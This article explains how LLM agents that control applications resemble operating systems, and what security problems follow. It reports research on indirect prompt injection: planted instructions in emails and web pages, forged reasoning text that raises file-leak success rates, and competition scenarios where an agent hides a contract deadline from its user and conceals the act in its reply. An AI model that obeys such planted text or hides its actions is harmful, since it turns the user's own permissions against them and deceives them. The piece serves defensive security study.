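# Security risks of AI models that control applications like an operating system

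## How a language model comes to control other software

A large language model is a program that produces text. Between 2022 and 2026, software companies connected such models to other programs so that a model's output could open a file, send a message, run a command or install an extension. On an ordinary computer, the user and the operating system do these things. A controller is a language model with the software that lets it act on other programs. Most of the literature calls this an agent.

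Controllers raise security problems because they read text from many sources, including some that strangers can write to, while acting with the permissions of the person who runs them. An attacker who steers a controller may get access to the mailbox, the disk and the command line together, rather than to a single program such as a calendar. A controller can also do damage without an attacker if it does something its user never asked for.

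### What the model does and what the harness adds

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Ordinary code picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The model is a large file of numbers, called parameters. Llama 70B, for example, has 70 billion parameters of two bytes each, which makes a file of 140 gigabytes (Willison, 2023, *Intro to Large Language Models*).

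That calculation does not access a disk or a network. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ring-0 by Default* that a model in isolation has no side effects and no lasting state. If a model on its own produces the sentence "I have deleted the file", the file is still there.

According to Li and colleagues, four additions turned language models from text predictors into working systems. First, research systems such as ReAct and Toolformer supplied an action loop, in which the model could request an outside tool and use the result in its next step. Second, function calling, and later the Model Context Protocol (MCP), standardized those requests. Third, files, notes and retrieval systems stored information for later sessions to load. Fourth, developers added installable packages, schedules, background tasks and checkpoints. By 2026, coding agents combined all four and ran with the developer's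 full privileges.

The harness is the ordinary program around the model. It builds the model's input, looks for requests in the model's output, carries them out and returns the results to the model. The context window is all the text the model reads at one step, and it has a maximum size. A tool is a program with defined arguments, such as one that writes a file, queries a calendar or runs a shell command. A tool call is a structured request in the model's output that names a tool and supplies its arguments. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts Willison's definition, which is that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

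### One request through the control loop

Pirch and colleagues illustrate the loop with a user who asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. In the slightly condensed version of their algorithm below, *I* stands for the files that describe the controller's identity, *M* for its long-term memory, *T* for its tools, *S* for the descriptions of its skills and *C* for its stored sessions.

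```
repeat forever:
    wait for an event e
    C_e = the part of C that belongs to this session
    M_e = the part of M that is relevant to e
    system prompt  p_s = f(I, M_e, T, S, C_e)
    user prompt    p_u = e
    message list   L   = [p_s, p_u]
    at most max times:
        x = model(L), then append x to L
        if x is a tool call:
            run that tool from T, then append its result to L
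        if the task is finished: stop
    show the user the displayable part of L
```

The event is usually a message from the user. It can also be a notice from another web service or a scheduled trigger, so a controller may start work while nobody is watching. A gateway filters these events, for example by accepting only those from a list of approved accounts.

The harness then assembles the context window. The function *f* joins the identity files, relevant memory, tool and skill descriptions, and session history into a system prompt, the text placed before the request. For the weather task, the prompt includes descriptions of a weather tool and a spreadsheet tool, and a stored note of where the user lives.

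A run might take three passes through the inner loop. On the first pass, the model outputs a call to the weather tool with the user's location and next week's dates. The harness parses the call, contacts the weather service and appends the forecast to the message list. On the second pass, the model receives the longer list and outputs a call to the spreadsheet tool with the forecast arranged in rows. The harness writes the file and appends a confirmation. On the third pass, the model tells the user that the spreadsheet is ready, and the loop ends. If the model never signals that the task is complete, the harness stops after the maximum number of passes.

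The model can affect the outside world only at the line where the harness runs a tool, so a check that must hold whatever the model produces has to be at that line or below it. The forecast came from an outside service, but it goes into the same message list as the user's request, and the model reads both in the same way. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which someone places instructions in content that the model will read.

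The user may see very little of this, perhaps only the message "the spreadsheet is ready" and not the calls that produced it. The gateway and its settings determine which messages reach the screen. Pirch and colleagues warn that intermediate messages can contain sensitive data that no one meant to display.

### Tool servers, skills, memory and sub-agents

Most controllers ship with a few core tools and gain others later. A tool server is a separate program that provides tools to a controller, usually over MCP. Li and colleagues compare tool servers to device drivers because loading one adds to the operations available.

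A skill is an installable package that gives a controller instructions, and sometimes code, for a particular kind of task. Pirch and colleagues explain that a skill only describes how to reach a goal, while the model's output at run time determines which tools the harness calls. People often mistake a skill for a fixed workflow, but the same skill can lead to different actions on different runs, which makes it hard to review in advance. Marketplaces offered over a million skills by the time of their study.

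Stored memory is a set of notes that remain after a session ends. The controllers that Pirch and colleagues studied keep these notes in text files, with lasting lessons separate from daily notes. When the context window fills up, the harness can compact it by replacing the long history with a shorter summary. An error or a planted sentence that survives compaction can influence later work.

A sub-agent is another model run that a controller starts to do part of its work. A coding agent might start one to search a large code base while the main run works on something else.

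The identity files hold the controller's name, its style and its user's preferences, and usually security guidance too. This guidance does not itself grant or block any ability. It works only by influencing the model's output, so later text in the context window can override it.

### The operating-system ideas involved

An operating system lets many programs share one machine and keeps them from damaging one another. Its lowest layer, the kernel, has full access to the hardware. A process is a running program with restricted rights. According to the textbook chapter *The Kernel Abstraction*, a process needs the kernel's permission to read another process's memory, write to the disk or change hardware settings.

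The processor enforces this division through privilege levels. It checks each instruction in user mode and blocks the dangerous ones, but turns those checks off in kernel mode. Intel's x86 processors have four levels, and the most privileged is called ring 0. According to the chapter, the extra levels have no known use in macOS, Windows or Linux, so in practice the distinction is between the kernel and everything else.

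Programs still need to read files, and they do so through system calls. The Arpaci-Dusseau textbook chapter *Mechanism* (2019) sets out the sequence:

1. The program puts the number of the service it wants, and the arguments, in an agreed place.
2. It executes a special trap instruction, which jumps into the kernel and raises the privilege level in the same step.
3. The kernel looks up the number, checks the arguments and does the work if the rules allow it.
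4. A return instruction lowers the privilege level and hands control back to the program.

The program can request a service by number, but it cannot choose which kernel code runs. Without this restriction, file permissions would be useless, because any process could read the whole disk directly. Early Unix had about twenty system calls, and most current systems have a few hundred.

A tool call resembles a system call because the model can only name an operation from a list, which the harness then performs. However, the processor does not change mode between the model and the harness. Pirch and colleagues found that many OpenClaw-style assistants (open-source personal controllers, described below) keep the model, tools, memory and file access in one application, at one level of trust. The host's operating system treats the whole controller as an ordinary process belonging to the user. Its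 kernel still checks every system call, but only against the user's permissions, so it can determine whether the user may open a file but not whether the assistant's task requires it.

The principle of least privilege addresses that gap. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder stated that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the harm from an accident and shortens the list of programs to examine after a privilege has been misused. The weather task needs access to the forecast service and one spreadsheet, but not to the mailbox.

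#### The reference monitor

A permission needs a mechanism to enforce it. The standard account of that mechanism comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Earlier defences kept outsiders away from the machine but did not protect against a malicious user who had legitimate access and could write programs.

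Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. Its rules form a table with a row for each subject (a user or program that makes requests) and a column for each object (something a subject might use). Each cell lists the operations that the subject may perform on the object. For the weather task, the row would have "read" under the forecast service, "write" under one spreadsheet and nothing under the mailbox.

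The mechanism that applies the table has to meet three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof, because a program that can alter the check can switch it off.
- The system must invoke it on every access. Any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

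Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial system, a Honeywell machine running an operating system called GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But programs called the GCOS supervisor to read or write a device, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended, so it broke the requirement that the check always run. GCOS as a whole also failed the requirements for a monitor. With its supporting software it came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several teams had broken into it, which showed that it could be tampered with.

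GCOS had a working check, but a second, more powerful program acted on the user's behalf without going through it. A harness can have the same flaw if one of its tools checks file paths and another reaches the same files without that check.

Reference monitors also depend on knowing who made each request, which they cannot establish themselves. Anderson assumed that the system could positively identify every user at all times, and Saltzer and Schroeder required a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. This is hard in a controller because the model reads the user's words, tool results and stored notes together before it makes a tool call, and the call carries no reliable mark of which of them prompted it.

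### The "LLM OS" idea

People began comparing language models with operating systems before most of the current products existed. On 28 September 2023, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted that a fuller picture was emerging of language models as "the kernel process of a new Operating System", rather than as chatbots. Karpathy (2023) had in mind a model that coordinates text, sound and images and can write and run code. He developed the idea in a one-hour introductory talk that November. According to Willison's note on the talk, Karpathy discusses the operating-system comparison at minute 42 and begins a substantial section on security, including prompt injection, at minute 45.

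Later engineering work extended the analogy to memory. *MemGPT* (2023) borrowed virtual memory, in which an operating system moves data between working memory and disk so that working memory seems larger than it is. MemGPT treats the context window as working memory and an outside database as the disk. The model's output can call functions that search the database or save a fact, and the system moves passages into and out of the context window accordingly. The paper tests this design on long documents and extended conversations, both of which overflow a fixed context window. According to the survey *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), the project later became the Letta platform, and its successors include MemOS and MemoryOS.

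If a system with this kind of memory archives too much, the model has no sign that a crucial fact is in storage. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls this "memory blindness" and observes that such failures tend to be silent, so finding them requires detailed logs, which few systems keep.

AIOS, a research project whose position paper appeared in December 2023, extended the analogy to the whole machine, likening the model to the kernel, the context window to working memory, and tools to peripheral devices. The project also built its own kernel, which schedules resources for agents as an ordinary kernel does for applications.

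Li and colleagues observe that MemGPT and AIOS treat the agent as an application and build a new operating system underneath it. They also observe that Karpathy's post and the AIOS position paper assign operating-system roles to the parts of an agent but do not cover which of an operating system's protections the agent has. Their own work starts from the claim that the agents already on developers' machines occupy the position of an operating system, whether or not anyone designed them to. Writers still disagree about whether the model best matches the kernel, the user or the processor.

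To support their claim, Li and colleagues set three criteria:

- **It shares out resources.** The agent divides the host's processes, files, network connections and memory among activities that run at the same time, such as the main task, sub-agents and background jobs.
- **It mediates access.** Those activities reach outside resources only through a fixed interface that the agent controls, which is the tool call.
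- **It keeps state between sessions.** Memory, settings and schedules survive the end of a session and shape the next one.

A plain chatbot meets none of the three criteria. A model that can call tools but remembers nothing meets only one, mediated access. A modern coding agent meets all three.

The criteria describe functions, so a system can meet all of them and protect nothing, as many early operating systems did. "Mediates" here means only that requests go through the harness, whether or not the harness ever refuses one. The definition is still useful for security work because it identifies systems in which one program stands between many activities and everything the user owns.

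### Where controllers run now

Coding agents are the best-documented systems in which a language model controls other software. They work in a developer's project folder, where they edit files, run commands and fetch web pages. Li and colleagues checked the documentation and source code of three command-line products (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) and two open platforms (OpenHands and AutoGPT) for thirteen functions typical of an operating system. All five had an action loop, a tool interface, persistent memory, installable skills, network access and some form of sandbox (an enforced limit on what a program can reach). Support for sub-agents, scheduled jobs and messages between agents varied more, but the researchers found at least a partial version of every function documented for all five.

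Personal assistants such as OpenClaw have access to more of a person's life. OpenClaw is an open-source controller, released in November 2025, that runs on the user's own machine. It handles local files, shell commands, mail, calendars and online accounts, and needs the login credentials for those accounts. Users have also connected such assistants to smart-home devices and stock trading. By May 2026, the project had over 360,000 stars on GitHub, the main code-sharing site, and ranked sixth among all projects there. Stars are bookmarks, so they indicate interest rather than the number of installations.

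Several related projects make different trade-offs. Pirch and colleagues selected the most-starred example of each approach. OpenClaw prioritizes broad functionality. IronClaw has fewer features but tighter restrictions, and Nanobot's code is small enough to read. Nvidia's NemoClaw wraps an existing agent in a secured environment instead of rebuilding it.

The two research groups differ over which products deserve the most concern. Pirch and colleagues left coding agents out of their study because they judged the agents' tools and privileges to be more tightly controlled. Li and colleagues studied coding agents because these run with all of the developer's permissions by default. Both descriptions can be accurate, since OpenClaw-style assistants accept extensions from more sources and have access to more accounts, while a coding agent may run on a professional's machine that holds valuable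 source code and passwords.

Chat assistants connected to mail and files look like ordinary chatbots, but their vendors have given them tools to search a mailbox or open shared documents. The harness usually runs on the vendor's servers. Its reach depends mostly on the account access that the user or an employer has granted, and much less on the local disk. Such an assistant may meet only the criterion of mediated access until the vendor adds lasting memory and background tasks.

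Browser and desktop agents operate software through its graphical interface. The harness gives the model a screenshot or a text version of the screen, and the model's output specifies clicks and keystrokes. These agents have few tools, but one click in a logged-in browser can approve a payment or change a password. Li and colleagues excluded them from their comparison, noting that OpenAI had discontinued one such product, Operator, in 2025. Their findings about file tools and shells therefore do not directly apply to these agents.

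## What the operating-system comparison explains

Using the operating-system comparison for security requires deciding which part of the machine the language model corresponds to. Writers have given three answers, which lead to different defences.

| Part of the controller | Model as kernel | Model as untrusted user | Model as processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Kernel | User | Processor |
| Context window | Working memory | Working memory | Part of the processor |
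| Harness | No separate role | Kernel | Operating system |
| Tools | Peripheral devices | System calls | System calls, with tool servers as device drivers |
| Main defence | Train the model | Make the harness check every request | Build the missing protections into the harness |

### Three places to put the model

In the 2023 post, Karpathy compared the model to the kernel process, whose decisions nothing checks. In that position, the model's own behaviour determines security, so developers have to train it to refuse harmful requests and to ignore instructions planted in documents. The comparison fairly describes how much power many controllers give the model, since by default its output runs with all of the user's permissions. But as a security design, it fails Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to analyse completely, because nobody can completely analyse a model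 with billions of parameters.

Pirch and colleagues reverse the roles, treating the model as an untrusted user and the harness as the kernel that has to check its requests. A kernel is designed to treat any program as potentially hostile, and the harness should treat any tool call the same way. The mapping also helps to find faults in existing products. All four assistants they examined put trusted and untrusted data into one context window, which in operating-system terms is a failure to isolate processes.

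*AgentKernel* (2026) builds on a similar idea by adding a compulsory security layer between the agent and the host's kernel, which still controls memory and devices. The new layer controls which content may enter the context window, how much trust a stored note inherits, and what a tool may do on the host. It denies anything its policies do not allow.

The harness can't simply look up the "user's" rights, though, because the model has none of its own and those of the person it works for are too broad. Someone has to write a narrower set of rights for each task.

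Li and colleagues treat the model and its context window as the processor, and everything around them as the operating system. That includes the harness and the files, processes and network connections it manages. A processor executes instructions without judging their purpose, so this mapping also puts the defence outside the model. By 2025, Karpathy had moved in the same direction, describing the model in *Software is Changing (Again)* as "acting as the CPU", with the context window as memory.

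The processor comparison is too generous to the model in one respect, because a language model has no counterpart to a processor's privilege levels.

The second and third mappings both lead to the conclusion that enforcement belongs outside the model. Pirch and colleagues start with the parts of an assistant and find an operating-system role for each. Li and colleagues instead start with the protections and functions in operating-system textbooks and look for each one in the agent, which can reveal any that the agent lacks entirely.

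### The map of 116 mechanisms

The textbook list has 116 mechanisms in 19 subsystems, such as files, scheduling, networking and identity. For each mechanism, Li and colleagues looked for a counterpart in the documentation and source code of five products and in research published from 2022 to 2026. They then checked each counterpart against Anderson's three requirements. A rule that exists only as an instruction to the model failed all three.

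| Verdict | Meaning | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent ("isomorphic") | It works as in an operating system, so existing defences carry over | Reading a file | 11 |
| Degraded | The function exists, but protection depends on the model's compliance or on a check that another route avoids | A limit on file paths in one tool | 26 |
| Missing | The researchers found no counterpart | A memory limit for each task | 65 |
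| Mutated | It exists but behaves differently | Resuming a session restores text, not the running state | 14 |

These four counts add up to 116. Li and colleagues also label nine mechanisms "novel", and the breakdown by subsystem shows that these nine are included in the four counts. For example, all six resource-accounting mechanisms are missing, and one of them is also labeled novel. The label means that an otherwise familiar mechanism involves something specific to agents, such as the fact that tokens cost money.

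Li and colleagues consider "degraded" the most dangerous verdict because the system appears to have a protection. The missing mechanisms are concentrated in files (9 of 12), resource accounting (6 of 6), persistent state (6 of 8) and networking (5 of 6). Seven of the eleven equivalents provide ordinary functions, and only four provide protection: hooks (code that intercepts tool calls), separate memory for each process, virtualization and sandboxing. All four act at the boundary between the controller and the host computer.

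Li and colleagues attribute this imbalance to how the two kinds of software developed. Operating-system designers added protections over decades in response to particular threats and assumed a running program might be hostile. Agent developers added similar functions within about three years and assumed the model would cooperate.

The counts do not measure how exposed a user is. Each mechanism counts once, so a missing debugger counts as much as a missing privilege boundary. The map also covers only the inside of the controller, so a strong sandbox around the whole program may prevent a lot of damage without changing any verdict about what is missing inside.

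Most of the verdicts are also untested. For 84 of the 116 mechanisms (72 per cent), the evidence is the researchers' own analysis of documentation and design. Experiments support 25 verdicts and published work on agents supports 10, with three supported by both. A "missing" verdict means only that the researchers found no counterpart. They accept that a single piece of code that blocks the operation regardless of the model's output would disprove a "degraded" verdict.

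### Testing 25 of the verdicts

Li and colleagues ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Each run began in a fresh container, an isolated environment on the test machine, without internet access. All three products used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol, and ran unattended. The researchers tested each permission mode separately, from the default to a "bypass" mode that skips approvals.

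In the scripted runs, a script replaced the model and issued fixed tool calls to test whether the harness blocks an action regardless of what a model outputs. In the real-model runs, the model chose the actions, which shows whether the action happens in practice. The researchers repeated each real-model test five times. One experiment also included runs in which the script played the agent and the model decided whether to approve its actions.

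The researchers judged each result by inspecting the container's files and processes, because a tool can return a success message when nothing has happened. They counted an action as blocked only after confirming that the agent had attempted it.

The experiments covered 25 mechanisms. The results matched the earlier analysis for 16, made it more precise for 7 and changed the verdict for 2, both from "missing" to "degraded". All three products had stable task identifiers and a way to identify the sender of a message between agents, but neither was reliable. The documentation had suggested that both were missing. The final count of 65 missing mechanisms includes these corrections.

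Testing led Li and colleagues to refine their account of some mechanisms, including the system clock. They had expected that any text in the context window could change the date the agent relied on. They planted a false date in a note and gave the agents two tasks that depended on the date, a certificate renewal and a ban on software changes. The false date changed no decision in 30 runs, because the agents checked the computer's clock. But when a tool returned a false time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs.

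Li and colleagues argue that at least half of the 116 mechanisms would still be missing if the untested verdicts changed at the same rate as the tested ones. Their arithmetic is correct. Two of the 25 tested verdicts changed, or 8 per cent, and the same rate would mean about seven corrections among the 84 untested verdicts, leaving at least 58 mechanisms missing. But the researchers chose the 25 mostly because documentation could not settle them, and they acknowledge that the tested mechanisms are not a sample, so the error rate among the others could be higher or lower.

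Because all the products ran on the same model, differences between them must come from the software around it, which is what the researchers wanted to study. But Claude Code and Gemini CLI normally run their own vendors' models, which might choose different actions. With only five runs per test, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate extended down to 57 per cent even when all five gave the same result. The study measured whether protections exist and hold, and did not estimate attack success rates.

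### Familiar attacks and unfamiliar problems

Li and colleagues use the comparison to argue that several attacks on agents are old attacks under new names. Planting false notes in an agent's memory is tampering with a data store that has no integrity check. Running up a token bill is denial of service on a system with no resource limits. A tool description that contains hidden instructions resembles a malicious device driver. Indirect prompt injection is control-flow hijacking, in which outside data determines what a program does next.

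They conclude that defending against these attacks requires the missing operating-system mechanisms but no new theory. This is convincing for the notes and the token bill, because engineers know how to build integrity checks and spending limits. It is less convincing for prompt injection. Operating systems resist control-flow hijacking partly because a processor can treat instructions and data differently, which a language model cannot do reliably.

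The researchers also list five problems that they say have no operating-system counterpart:

1. The agent writes its own audit log. In an operating system the kernel writes it, so the program under audit cannot alter the record.
2. A resumed session trusts whatever the saved file contains. Anyone who can edit that file can insert instructions.
3. The agent has no trusted clock, so a time that a tool returns can mislead any decision that depends on the date.
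4. Errors arrive as ordinary text instead of numeric codes. Whoever controls the text of an error can influence the agent's next action.
5. Tokens are both a computing resource and a cost. Operating-system limits on memory or processor time do not cap a bill.

Li and colleagues say that in the first two cases the operating-system mechanism exists but has lost the property that made it trustworthy, so "no counterpart" overstates the difference. They also propose familiar solutions, including a log outside the agent's reach, a time supplied by the harness and a token budget that stops a task. These five problems come from missing engineering, and developers could fix them without changing the model.

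A more serious flaw in the comparison is that it leaves out the model. An operating system chooses which process runs next with a fixed algorithm, which an engineer can read to predict its behavior. In a controller, the model selects the next action using everything in its context window. Its output is probabilistic, so the same request can lead to different actions, and a change in wording can also change the action. Karpathy's notes to *Software Is Changing (Again)* describe language models as "people spirits", or stochastic simulations of people.

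A good test result is less reassuring for an AI model than for ordinary software. A conventional access check that works correctly refuses the same forbidden request every time, but an attack on a model can fail many times and then succeed. If an attack has a 1 in 100 chance of working and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries a hundred times has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

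### SQL injection

Security engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. SQL is a language for querying databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text directly into a query, the visitor can enter SQL and the database will execute it.

Parameterised queries prevent this. The website sends the database a query with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database treats that text only as a value to fill the blank, so nothing in it can become a command.

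Both attacks work because a system handles data as instructions. Schneier, in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), traces the same fault to the telephone network of the 1960s, where callers could make free calls by playing a 2,600 Hz tone into a pay phone. AT&T could change its tones or try to keep them secret, but voices and control signals still used the same channel. The weakness remained until a new standard, Signaling System 7, separated the two in the 1980s.

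The comparison correctly predicts that attackers will look wherever outside text joins a developer's instructions. It also explains why blocking known attacks is a poor defence, since an attacker can always find another wording. But it wrongly implies that prompt injection has an equivalent of the parameterised query.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published this objection in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that a database treats instructions and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions, or can mark which passages are data, but these methods add a distinction that the model itself does not make. He thinks there is a good chance no one will ever fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. Schneier agrees that today's models cannot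 separate data from commands, but expects that a researcher will eventually find a way.

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that outsiders can always trick into misusing its permissions. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker could directly use every tool the model can call, and limit those tools with ordinary code. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong choice.

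He sees a warning in the history of SQL injection. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. He fears a similar wave as companies build language models into most of their applications. The forecast is plausible, but the earlier wave ended because engineers could adopt a complete fix.

### The deceived employee

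The model is also often compared to an office assistant who falls for a fraudulent email. Both have legitimate access and act on a message that looks like ordinary work. This comparison accounts for persuasion, which the computing analogies explain poorly. As the comparison suggests, training will reduce mistakes without eliminating them. The comparison also points to precautions that do not depend on anyone's judgement, such as spending limits and a second signature for large payments.

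One reader of Schneier's essay objected that people trust human assistants even though they can also be tricked. Schneier replied that the important questions are how often human and AI assistants make mistakes and whether they make the same kinds. People have thousands of years of experience with human errors, while the errors of AI assistants are new and still changing. An employer who relies on experience with human errors may check an AI assistant for the wrong ones. Another reader expected a good human assistant to question a request to forward private emails and delete the evidence, or to report it to the company's security staff, whereas the AI assistant in Schneier's example complies.

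Employees also learn from being deceived, but a language model does not build up lasting expertise from its work once training is over. In a post that the newsletter Latent Space reproduced, Karpathy compares the model to a coworker with anterograde amnesia, which prevents a person from forming new long-term memories. A controller can store a warning for later sessions, but an attacker may be able to plant a note in the same place.

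One deception can also spread further than the comparison suggests. Many organisations use copies of the same model, so wording that deceives one controller may also deceive others with similar harnesses and permissions. By contrast, a fraudster who fools one employee still has to fool the next, who may be more suspicious.

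## How text the model reads can take control of it

A language model cannot keep commands apart from data as a database does, because of how software prepares its input.

### One sequence of tokens

A harness stores a conversation as separate messages: the developer's rules, the user's request, the model's earlier output and the results of tool calls. These messages are joined into a single sequence before the model runs.

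1. Software joins the messages into one long text. At the start of each message it puts a marker for the message's role, such as "system" for the developer's rules, "user" for requests, "assistant" for the model's answers and "tool" for results from outside.
2. A tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens, turns the whole text into a list of numbers, markers included.
3. The model processes the list with one set of parameters. What it computes at each position depends on everything before that position, so a sentence from a web page can affect every later step.

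The markers are tokens like any others. Nothing forces the model to treat the text after a "tool" marker as information rather than instructions, and how reliably it does so depends on its training.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces the markers to labels that early users gave the speakers in their prompts so that a model would answer a question instead of continuing it with another question. Developers replaced these labels with special tokens that only their own software could insert, and later began relying on the tokens for security as well.

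Besides parameterised queries, web developers use escaping, which replaces each character that has a special meaning, such as the quotation mark that ends a value, with a harmless substitute. Both methods work because a database language has a formal grammar that specifies what can begin or end a command.

A provider can escape the role markers so that a web page cannot contain a real one. This does not block instructions written in ordinary sentences, because English has no special character that turns a statement into an instruction and could be escaped. A parameterised query relies on a component that finishes parsing the command before the data arrives, whereas a model derives its next action from the whole sequence at once.

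Deleting every instruction from outside text would not work, because users sometimes want the model to follow those instructions. For example, a user may ask a coding agent to follow the installation guide in a project folder. Whether a sentence counts as data or as an instruction depends on what the user asked the model to do.

### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection is direct when the user writes the attack, and indirect when the attack arrives in content that the controller fetches. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) credits Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023) with formalizing the distinction. Greshake and colleagues' paper, *Not what you've signed up for*, dealt with indirect attacks on real applications built on language models.

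Direct and indirect attacks harm different people. A direct attacker usually wants the model to break its developer's rules, and the controller generally has only permissions that the attacker already has. In an indirect attack, the user is the victim. For example, an attacker sends the user an email. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the controller reads the attacker's text while holding the user's permissions. The attacker needs no account on the system and no contact with the user beyond that email.

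Developers have had more success against direct attacks than indirect ones. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks and 3.77 per cent of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports scores for the newer GPT-6 Sol that correspond to failure rates of 0.01 and 2.87 per cent. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and the direct and indirect tests use different attacks, so their failure rates are only roughly comparable. Part of the gap may arise because a model can refuse a user who tries to override the rules, but it has to let a tool result influence its next step.

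### How models judge who is speaking

A model could resist a planted instruction by representing the text as tool output, and therefore as data, whatever its wording. It could also recognize a kind of attack that appeared in its training, such as a request to send a password file to a stranger. Only the first method would carry over to new kinds of attack.

Ye and colleagues tested which kind current models have. They built role probes, small classifiers that take the numbers inside a model as it processes text and estimate which role the model has assigned to each token. To train a probe, they wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in the markers of five roles in turn, including one for the model's private reasoning. Because the passages were identical across roles, the probe could learn only the difference that the markers make.

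The researchers then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening. With the correct markers in place, the probe identified the model's reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85 per cent. The figure was 83 per cent with all markers removed and 85 per cent with the entire conversation wrapped in "user" markers. In the last case, the probe gave the same passages a 2 per cent probability of being user text. The style of the text determined how the model represented it, and the markers made almost no difference.

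The same thing happened when a tool result contained text written like a user's request, which is the pattern that threatens controllers. Across four models and 200 real conversations, such text still registered as user text with a probability of 76 to 88 per cent, and as tool output with a probability of at most 20 per cent.

The probe readings also predicted which attacks would succeed. The researchers hid the same instruction in web pages, telling the model to leak a file, and ran 1,000 attempts with 212 different framings around it. The success rate rose from 2 per cent where the instruction registered least as user text to 70 per cent where it registered most.

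In another experiment, an agent with access to a shell and a secret file had to summarize a web page. Ordinary planted commands succeeded in at most 2 per cent of attempts on every model except one, where they succeeded in 26 per cent. When the researchers added text that imitated the model's own reasoning, the rates rose to between 56 and 70 per cent. In a related test with harmful chat requests, success fell from 61 to 10 per cent when another model rewrote the imitations to remove their characteristic style but keep the argument. Absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones, which suggests that the models' responses did not depend on the quality of the argument.

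A passage also registers less as system text the further it is from the beginning of a long system prompt, and adding more system markers did not correct this. If a developer writes several pages of security rules, the later pages may therefore be less effective.

In a blog post on 22 June, Willison (2026) took the paper to confirm that models cannot separate their own privileged text from untrusted input. The evidence is a little narrower, because the internal measurements cover four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the attacks with forged reasoning targeted six OpenAI models. Larger models with different training might keep roles apart better. For the models tested, the results explain why an attack can fail in one wording and succeed in another that means the same thing to a person.

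### The Gray Swan competition

Dziemian and colleagues measured how often skilled people succeed at indirect attacks. Their data come from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK and US government AI institutes and several model developers. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. Eighteen scenarios involved tools such as email or home automation, fifteen involved coding, and eight involved operating software through its on-screen interface.

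Each scenario began partway through a conversation. Participants controlled a fixed portion of one outside source, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement on a web page. They could see the whole conversation so far and the tools the agent had already used, and they knew which action they had to trigger. The agent then had one turn, in which it could make several tool calls.

Real attackers usually know less, so the researchers regard the results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. They did not test attackers who could respond to the agent's actions over several turns.

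The harmful actions resembled the agent's ordinary work. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent mail. The attacker has to get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user misses the deadline.

#### The concealment requirement

In 32 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. The researchers checked only the action in seven other scenarios and only the reply in two. To check the action, ordinary code compared what the agent did with the target. To check the reply, a language model graded it from 0 to 10 on criteria that always included concealment, and it had to score above 7 on each. The researchers required concealment because users tend to look at the final reply, and the full record of tool calls is too long for most people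 to inspect.

The requirement lowers the reported rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and about half of those also passed the check on the reply, for an overall rate of 8.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 had an overall rate of 0.5 per cent and passed the check on the reply in about 24 per cent of the cases where it took the action, so it must have taken the action in about 2 per cent of attempts.

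#### Results and transfer between models

After removing duplicates and excluding a short opening round with four scenarios, the researchers counted 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2 per cent) succeeded. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scenarios with tools were the most vulnerable at 4.8 per cent, followed by screen-based work at 3.1 per cent and coding at 2.5 per cent.

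Participants found at least one working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, even though only a small share of their attempts on it succeeded. They found at least one on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between scores on a difficult science test and attack success was weak and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 per cent against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more to a model's safety than its general ability.

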